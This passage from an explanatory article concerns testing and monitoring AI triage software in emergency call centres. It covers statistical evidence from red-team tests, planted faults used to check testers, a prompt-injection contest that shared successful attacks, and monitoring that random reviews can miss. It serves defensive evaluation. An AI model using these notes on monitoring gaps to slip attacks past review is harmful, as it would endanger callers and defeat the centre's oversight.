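Withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking whether the training works or whether it makes staff doubt genuine callers, such as those with limited English. The associations could let independent researchers test the training under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results without the questions. The organisers of the 2026 prompt-injection contest did something similar. They published 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but not on any closed one, gave each company the attacks on its own models, and shared the full collection with British and American government institutes.

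### What imperfect tests are good for

Testing is still useful despite these limits. A single failure that testers can reproduce proves that the fault exists, however unrealistic the rest of the test was. Engineers can then repair it before a caller encounters it.

Clean results can also be strong evidence about common failures. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of a certain kind of prompt. By Kaur's method, 520 independent prompts without a failure multiply the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by about 14.

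Kaur calculates that testers comparing two versions need about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. They can often use fewer by giving both versions the same calls and counting only the calls that just one version fails. If the old version alone fails on ten calls and the new one alone fails on two, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, provided the calls are independent.

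When skilled testers find nothing, the result is worth more if they have shown that they can find a fault. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a system with a known weakness. A centre could plant a fault in a copy of its triage model without telling the testers where it is. If q₁ is the chance that they report a serious fault in a faulty system and q₀ is the chance that they report one in an acceptable system, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by

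(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Let q₁ be the probability that testers report a serious fault when the system has one, and q₀ the probability that they report one when it does not. If they report no serious fault, and q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds that the system has one fall to one-ninth of their previous value. With q₀ = 0.85, the odds fall only to two-thirds, because these testers report serious faults in almost every system. If a team makes 100 calls, each based on what it learned from the last, the calls count as one trial and the odds are updated only once.

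The evidence a centre needs depends on the claim it wants to make:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This attack works on this version | One failure that testers can reproduce |
| The model fails on fewer than 0.1% of calls of this kind | About 3,000 independent calls of that kind, with no failures |
| The new version fails less often than the old one on these calls | Enough calls on which only one version fails, mostly the old one |
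| Skilled testers with this much time and access could not break the system | An adaptive test by people who found a planted fault |
| The software cannot lower a call-taker's priority | A proof about the rule that combines the two priorities |
| No caller can mislead the system | No test could support this |

### Watching the system in use

Continuous monitoring can narrow several of these gaps because it covers real callers, current software and call-takers doing their normal work. Each month, a centre could have experienced staff review 250 calls chosen at random from those the software handled alone or gave a low priority. If they found no serious errors in a year, the 3,000 calls reviewed would support an upper bound of about 0.1% on the serious error rate, as long as the software and the mix of calls stayed the same. The count should restart after a major update, when one month without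 a serious error would support an upper bound of 1.2%.

Random reviews would still miss most attacks, because attacks are rare. The centre could also watch for sudden changes in the share of calls at each priority, the number of blank transcripts, or the number of calls that call-takers move to a higher priority. A storm or a software update could cause such a change, so the centre would need to investigate before concluding that it was under attack.

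*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language models are tested, recommends continuous adversarial testing alongside monitoring, because current defences offer limited protection against strong attackers. For a call centre, that would mean testing with both new and old attacks after each update.

Incident reports can reveal faults that neither tests nor random reviews have found. Because many centres may use the same product, a report from one could protect the others. Sharing reports could also show that errors which seem isolated at each centre are part of a pattern. A useful report would give the software version, what the software got wrong and whether the call-taker noticed.

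The number of reports is a poor guide to how often a fault occurs. Drug safety has the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A rise in reports from call centres could mean the software has become worse or staff have become better at noticing its mistakes. An emergency that the software wrongly treats as minor may go unreported unless the centre finds out what happened to the caller.
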